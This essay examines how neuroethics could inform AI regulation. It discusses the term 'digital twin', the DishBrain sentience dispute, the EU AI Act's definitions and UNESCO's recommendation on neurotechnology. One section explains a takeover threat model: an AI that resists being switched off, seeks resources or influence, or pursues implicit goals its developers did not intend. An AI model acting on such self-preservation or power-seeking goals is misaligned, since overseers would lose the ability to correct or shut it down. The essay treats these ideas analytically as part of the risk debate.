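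Evers and Salles think it quite likely that the public will misunderstand "twin", but they did not test this. A fairly cheap survey could test it by describing the same model to some people as a "twin" and to others as a "targeted brain model". Other familiar words may be no better. Segerdahl commented that "copy" and "replica" are just as helpful and just as misleading as "twin". Evers and Salles themselves introduce a digital twin as a "digital replica".

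Their advice has not caught on everywhere. EBRAINS, the Human Brain Project's successor, still promotes a "Virtual Brain Twin", which its *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins* describes as a personalised digital replica of a person's brain network, though the word "network" limits the claim. *Digital Twins in Neuroscience* (Sandrone, 2024) quotes a definition of digital twins in general as "precise, virtual copies of machines or systems". The host of a UVA Data Points podcast (2026) called digital brain twins "computational replicas of human or animal brains". Evers and Salles wanted to avoid this picture. Scientists have continued to develop the models, so the term does not seem to have stopped the research.

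### "Sentient" neurons in a dish

The dispute over sentience began with DishBrain, an experiment reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, then connected the cells to a version of the arcade game Pong. Electrical signals indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a short, predictable signal after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

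The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not in the control conditions, which included chips without cells and cells that received no information about the ball. At first the human cells did worse than the chips without cells, but they ended with the longest rallies.

Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures met a formal definition of sentience, being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In March 2023, thirty scientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues), published in the journal *Neuron*. The DishBrain team replied in the same issue that it wanted to make such concepts testable and that it had added a clear definition before publication. Salles joined the exchange in *Neuron*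 with *Conceptual conundrums for neuroscience*, written with Karen Rommelfanger and a third colleague.

Salles and Farisco point out that "sentience" is ambiguous and often refers to a kind of consciousness that people consider morally important. A reader of the title could easily conclude that the cells feel something, and that the researchers may have harmed them by punishing their mistakes. The experiment gives no direct evidence that they feel anything. A computer program that learned Pong from feedback would arguably meet the same definition, and few people would think it could suffer.

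As with "digital twin", the researchers had a technical definition of the word, but the word still carried its everyday meaning. "Adaptive" or "responsive" would have described the result without suggesting that the cells feel anything. Changing the word would not have changed any of the measurements, and scientists could still have investigated separately whether such cultures might ever become conscious.

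The disputed word also appears in the full title of *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper on the experiment, which refers to "silicon sentience". A later study of the same system, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, describes it as displaying "simple biological intelligence". That wording doesn't suggest feeling, but it keeps "intelligence", the other word the thirty scientists had objected to.

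## What would it change in AI regulation, and how was it received?

Misleading words may give readers the wrong idea about a scientific experiment, and in legislation they may leave companies unsure whether a law applies to them. Farisco, Evers and Salles therefore want rule-making to begin with conceptual analysis. In their 2022 paper, they call regulatory reflection "blind" unless someone has examined the key concepts first.

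Other scholars had argued that regulators who want to go beyond a list of bans and encourage a positive ethical culture in AI need some idea of a good life and a good society, and of how AI could contribute to them. Farisco, Evers and Salles add that this vision would require considerable clarity about its main concepts and how AI might affect them.

Neither this paper nor its 2024 successor discusses the law in much detail. The 2022 paper mostly uses "regulation" to mean guidelines and professional codes. In 2024 Salles and Farisco mentioned the EU's AI Act, but only as one item in a survey of governance efforts. They don't discuss its articles, propose wording for a new rule or say who should do the conceptual work. A ministry that accepted the whole argument would still have to decide how to act on it, for example by hiring philosophers, commissioning a report or adding a stage to its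 consultations.

### Governing AI and neurotechnology together

Salles and Farisco observe that people have mostly debated the governance of AI separately from that of neurotechnology (devices and methods that record, interpret or alter nervous system activity). They think this separation "might not be fully adequate" and could even do harm if the aim is to find and fill gaps in regulation.

Suppose an employer gives staff headbands that record brain signals, and an AI program uses the signals to estimate how alert each wearer is. The headband may pick up signals without the wearer noticing, and the program may find patterns that reveal more than she agreed to share. Berger and Rossi (2023), in *AI and Neurotechnology*, add that most signals in the nervous system are outside people's awareness or control, so she can hardly know what she is disclosing. Removing her name from the recordings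 may not protect her, because brain data can be distinctive enough to identify someone.

In *Neuroethics Meets Artificial Intelligence*, published on The Neuroethics Blog in 2019, the ethicist Marcello Ienca noted that researchers had already trained programs to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease and mental illness in brain scans. He worried about such information reaching employers and health insurers. A headband gives a much cruder picture of the brain than a scanner, but an employer might be tempted to use it in the same way.

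Bias can enter at several points. Berger and Rossi point out that sensors may work less well with some types of hair. Salles and Farisco note that developers often use recordings from homogeneous groups, which affects what they regard as "normal" brain function. A worker with a harmless neurological difference might then get a low score for alertness. If one inspector examined only the headband and another only the software, both might find that their part works properly and could miss the problem, which is a good reason for regulators to work together.

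That doesn't mean they need a single law. The AI Act already bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. But its preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue from "emotion", so whether the ban covers the headband may depend on whether alertness is an emotion or a physical state, and the conceptual analysis that interests the authors has a direct legal use here.

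### Whose concepts?

Salles and Farisco also want those who govern these technologies to notice that people in different cultures may understand key terms differently. They say that participants in international debates often assume everyone sees the concepts, issues and solutions in the same way. They see good reasons to seek some agreement as the technologies spread, but they caution that a supposedly universal framework may hide differences that make it fail in practice, and that some communities may see it as a kind of colonialism.

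Salles and Farisco's evidence is mainly that concepts vary with time and place. For example, people once compared the brain to a telegraph or telephone and now compare it to a computer, and ideas of mental illness vary too. They don't give a case in which such a difference changed how a rule worked, though it is easy to imagine one. Where families usually make medical decisions together, a rule that requires only the patient's signature for a brain implant could leave out people whose agreement the patient considers essential.

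Salles and Farisco also report the criticism that neuroethics itself is rooted in Western culture and pays little attention to how social inequality affects neurological health. On this point, neuroethicists seem to have as much to learn as AI ethicists. Salles and Farisco look to a proposal by Karen Rommelfanger and Laura Specker Sullivan, who recommend searching for similarities against a background of differences, and for differences against a background of similarities. People could do this through multicultural meetings, joint research and training.

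Salles and Farisco admit that nobody has resolved the tension between respecting diversity and governing globally. Their request for definitions that hold across disciplines adds to this tension, because a definition that suits neuroscientists and AI researchers in Europe may not suit either group elsewhere.

### How the EU defines an AI system

The AI Act applies only to an "AI system", so the definition of that term determines who has to comply. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

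The Act's preamble explains "autonomy" as some independence from human involvement, so a system doesn't need free will or moral judgement to qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a scale from fully manual to fully automatic systems, and exclude only those that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to enter data still qualifies if it then produces a recommendation that nobody exactly specified.

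The three-step analysis is straightforward when autonomy has this meaning. One can attribute it to a machine. It is ethically relevant because a system that works with little human intervention may create additional risks. It also affects what people should do, since the Commission considers the level of autonomy important when providers plan human oversight. The result resembles what Farisco, Evers and Salles recommend, but this does not show that they influenced it. The Commission refers to work by the OECD and an international technical standard to explain the definition.

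Other parts of the guidelines are less clear. The Commission sometimes puts "learn" and "reason" in quotation marks, as if to warn readers, but elsewhere says without quotation marks that AI systems learn from experience. It also says that the reference to autonomy emphasizes a system's ability to interact with its environment. But a system can do that without being independent of people. A remote-controlled drone interacts with its environment constantly while a pilot directs every move.

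"Inference" also causes difficulty. The Commission calls it indispensable to an AI system, but says some systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" may still fall outside the definition. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* calls the definition opaque and says the guidelines "muddy the waters further".

The guidelines also extend into brain science, because the Commission counts biological systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity. This could include neurons on a chip like those in the DishBrain experiment, though the Act would apply only if they met the rest of the definition. This part of the definition depends only on whether the tissue computes, but whether it could ever feel anything would matter much more ethically. Neuroethicists have thought about that question for longer than most AI regulators. This overlap is a stronger argument for joint governance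 than a general comparison of the two fields.

### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

UNESCO already had a recommendation on the ethics of AI when its member states adopted another on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Neither is legally binding. Having two texts formally maintains the separation that Salles and Farisco criticise, but the content of the newer one crosses that boundary, because it covers both data from the nervous system and other data from which someone could infer a person's mental state.

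This extension matters because sensitive data can be defined by where it comes from or by what it reveals. A definition by origin would protect a recording of brain activity but not a phone's record of eye movements, even if an AI program could draw the same conclusion from both. In 2024 Salles and Farisco listed the relation between neural and mental data among the issues in the debate over regulation. UNESCO's drafters took a position on that relation, which required some conceptual analysis, though they may not have drawn on neuroethics.

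The recommendation is less useful for testing the proposal on culture. It addresses countries with very different traditions, and any differences in how they understand its terms would appear only when governments apply it.

### Can lawmakers manage with working definitions?

The EU's treatment of autonomy suggests that lawmakers can often write a usable definition without settling what the thing defined ultimately is. The definition needs to let people tell which systems a law covers. Lawmakers can also correct mistakes. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the European Commission says it will update the guidelines as new questions and uses arise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If lawmakers waited for philosophers to agree on what intelligence is, people would go unprotected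 in the meantime.

Farisco, Evers and Salles could reply that they asked lawmakers only to compare a term's different meanings, not to wait for agreement. A working definition fixes a term's meaning for one law, so it helps little when others use the term differently.

This could happen with a brain implant that Berger and Rossi describe, which reads brain signals, uses AI to predict an epileptic seizure and delivers stimulation to prevent it. The implant is highly autonomous in the AI Act's sense because it works without anyone intervening. The patient's autonomy depends on other things, such as whether she understood the treatment, agreed to it and can stop it. The implant may increase her autonomy by freeing her from seizures, or reduce it by changing her mood or choices in ways she doesn't notice. A regulator who wants to protect the patient's autonomy and limit the machine's would have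 to distinguish the two meanings.

This reply is convincing, but it supports a fairly modest practice. Drafters should check the words that one field borrows from another, and they can do so without delaying the rest of a law.

### Could analysis show that some fears are exaggerated?

Farisco, Evers and Salles expect conceptual analysis to affect regulators' priorities as well as their wording. They write that it "might reveal" that some fears, such as AI taking control of society, are misplaced or unrealistic. It might also show that such threats, even if realistic, are less imminent than others, so focusing on them could distract people from more pressing concerns. Farisco is more confident on The Ethics Blog, where he says neuroethics can help people avoid both hype and "disproportionate worries" about AI, which he counts among the biggest challenges for AI ethics.

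Analysis can correct some mistakes. If AI has no emotions, for example, the fear that it will come to resent people and seek revenge is misplaced. But the main argument that AI could take control depends on what a system can do and which goals it pursues, not on emotion or consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even with no fear of death. A much more capable system could have similar reasons to acquire money, computing power or influence, whatever its final goal.

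Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI system's objectives may be explicit, such as a reward that its developers tell it to maximise, or implicit, meaning that people can deduce them from its behaviour. Implicit objectives may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, and a system's objectives may differ from the purpose its provider intended. A system can have goals in this sense without the needs and feelings that Farisco, Evers and Salles associate with the goals of living things. Conceptual analysis could therefore make the fear of AI taking control more reasonable, by removing the assumption that only a conscious machine could be dangerous.

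The authors could answer that "taking control" needs analysis too. An AI system might carry out a plan to seize power, or people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Distinguishing these possibilities would be useful because they call for different precautions. But how likely either is depends on what AI systems can do, how they behave when their goals conflict with their instructions, and how well people can monitor them. The 2022 paper offers no evidence on these points and does not apply its three steps to the idea of an AI takeover.

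In 2023 Berger and Rossi described AI as "very far" from the intelligence of humans or even animals, though they listed control among the main issues in AI ethics. AI has advanced so much since then that judgements from those years about what is imminent are a poor guide in late 2026.

A threat that is years away may also need attention now if precautions take years to develop. Farisco, Evers and Salles have reason to accept this, since they object to an ethics that always comes late. Their worry about distraction is still partly justified, because regulators have limited time and biased systems already harm people. But regulators setting priorities would have to compare how severe the harms are and how long they take to prevent, as well as how soon they might occur.

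### How other scholars responded

Nobody appears to have published a direct critique of the 2022 paper or discussed its argument at length. The response consists mostly of citations and work on the same theme.

Some of that work is older, including Ienca's 2019 post, in which he wrote that researchers in the two fields could "no longer afford to operate in silos". He pointed to automated diagnosis, brain simulations, brain-computer interfaces and military uses of neurotechnology. He asked the two communities to be aware of each other's work, exchange information and possibly collaborate. He did not want them to aim for moral agreement, since he thought disagreement could help them make intellectual progress. His request was less demanding than Salles and Farisco's later call for shared definitions.

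Berger and Rossi argue largely in the opposite direction to the 2022 paper. They think neuroethics should learn from AI ethics, which already has training programmes, governance frameworks, laws and tools to reduce bias. In *Addressing neuroethics issues in practice* (2022), they draw on technology companies' experience to suggest how neuroethicists could move from principles to industrial practice. Berger similarly told ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that people might adapt some existing methods to neurotechnology.

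This partly counters the view that AI ethics is too abstract to guide action. AI ethicists may still neglect concepts, but they have practical experience that neuroethicists could use. Berger and Rossi also want neuroethicists to join AI ethics initiatives, where they say few now work. Their position is therefore compatible with that of Salles and her co-authors, though they expect neuroethics to benefit more from the exchange at first.

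The clearest sign of independent interest is a citation of the 2024 paper in the description of a one-hour session at the International Neuroethics Society's 2025 annual meeting in Munich. The organisers, Juhi Farooqui and Anna Wexler, cite Salles and Farisco alongside Berger and Rossi for the "deep resonances" between ethical considerations in AI and neurotechnology. But the session was about what the neurotechnology industry could learn from AI ethics. The organisers used the paper to support a comparison between the fields, which falls short of adopting its method or its proposals for regulation.

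Other activity comes from the authors themselves. Salles moderated a different session at the same meeting, on how states in Latin America and elsewhere could govern neurotechnology where it overlaps with AI, according to the programme for the International Neuroethics Society's *Neuroethics 2025* (2025). Farisco and Agata Ferretti edit BMC Neuroscience's *Neuroethics and AI*, a collection meant to advance collaboration between the two fields. These efforts may spread the idea, but they don't show that others have accepted it.

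A separate debate bears on whether collaboration between subfields is the right remedy. In 2022 Henrik Sætra and John Danaher argued that the ethics of technology had split into too many subfields, whose members discuss the same issues without talking to each other. They proposed handling most of these issues at the more general level of ethical theory and the philosophy of technology.

Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023), in *Divide and Rule?*, reply that Sætra and Danaher left out subfields with clearer boundaries, including neuroethics. They think some issues are specific to particular technologies, and that disciplines can share problems and methods without losing their purpose. Pareto Boada and Torras (2024), in *To each technology its own ethics?*, side with Sætra and Danaher. They argue that a separate ethics for each technology is inappropriate because the ethics of technology is a subsidiary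 applied ethics.

This affects the case for neuroethics, although none of it is a response to the 2022 paper. Salles and Farisco recommend the first two contributions without taking a side. Unlike them, Llorca Albareda and Rueda count neuroethics as an ethics of technology. If they are right, a critic could say that AI ethicists should take their conceptual problems to general philosophy instead of to another subfield. If neuroethics is a broader study of mind and brain, it may offer knowledge that a general ethics of technology lacks. That description fits the analysis of consciousness well, and much better than it fits the rules for an employer's headband.
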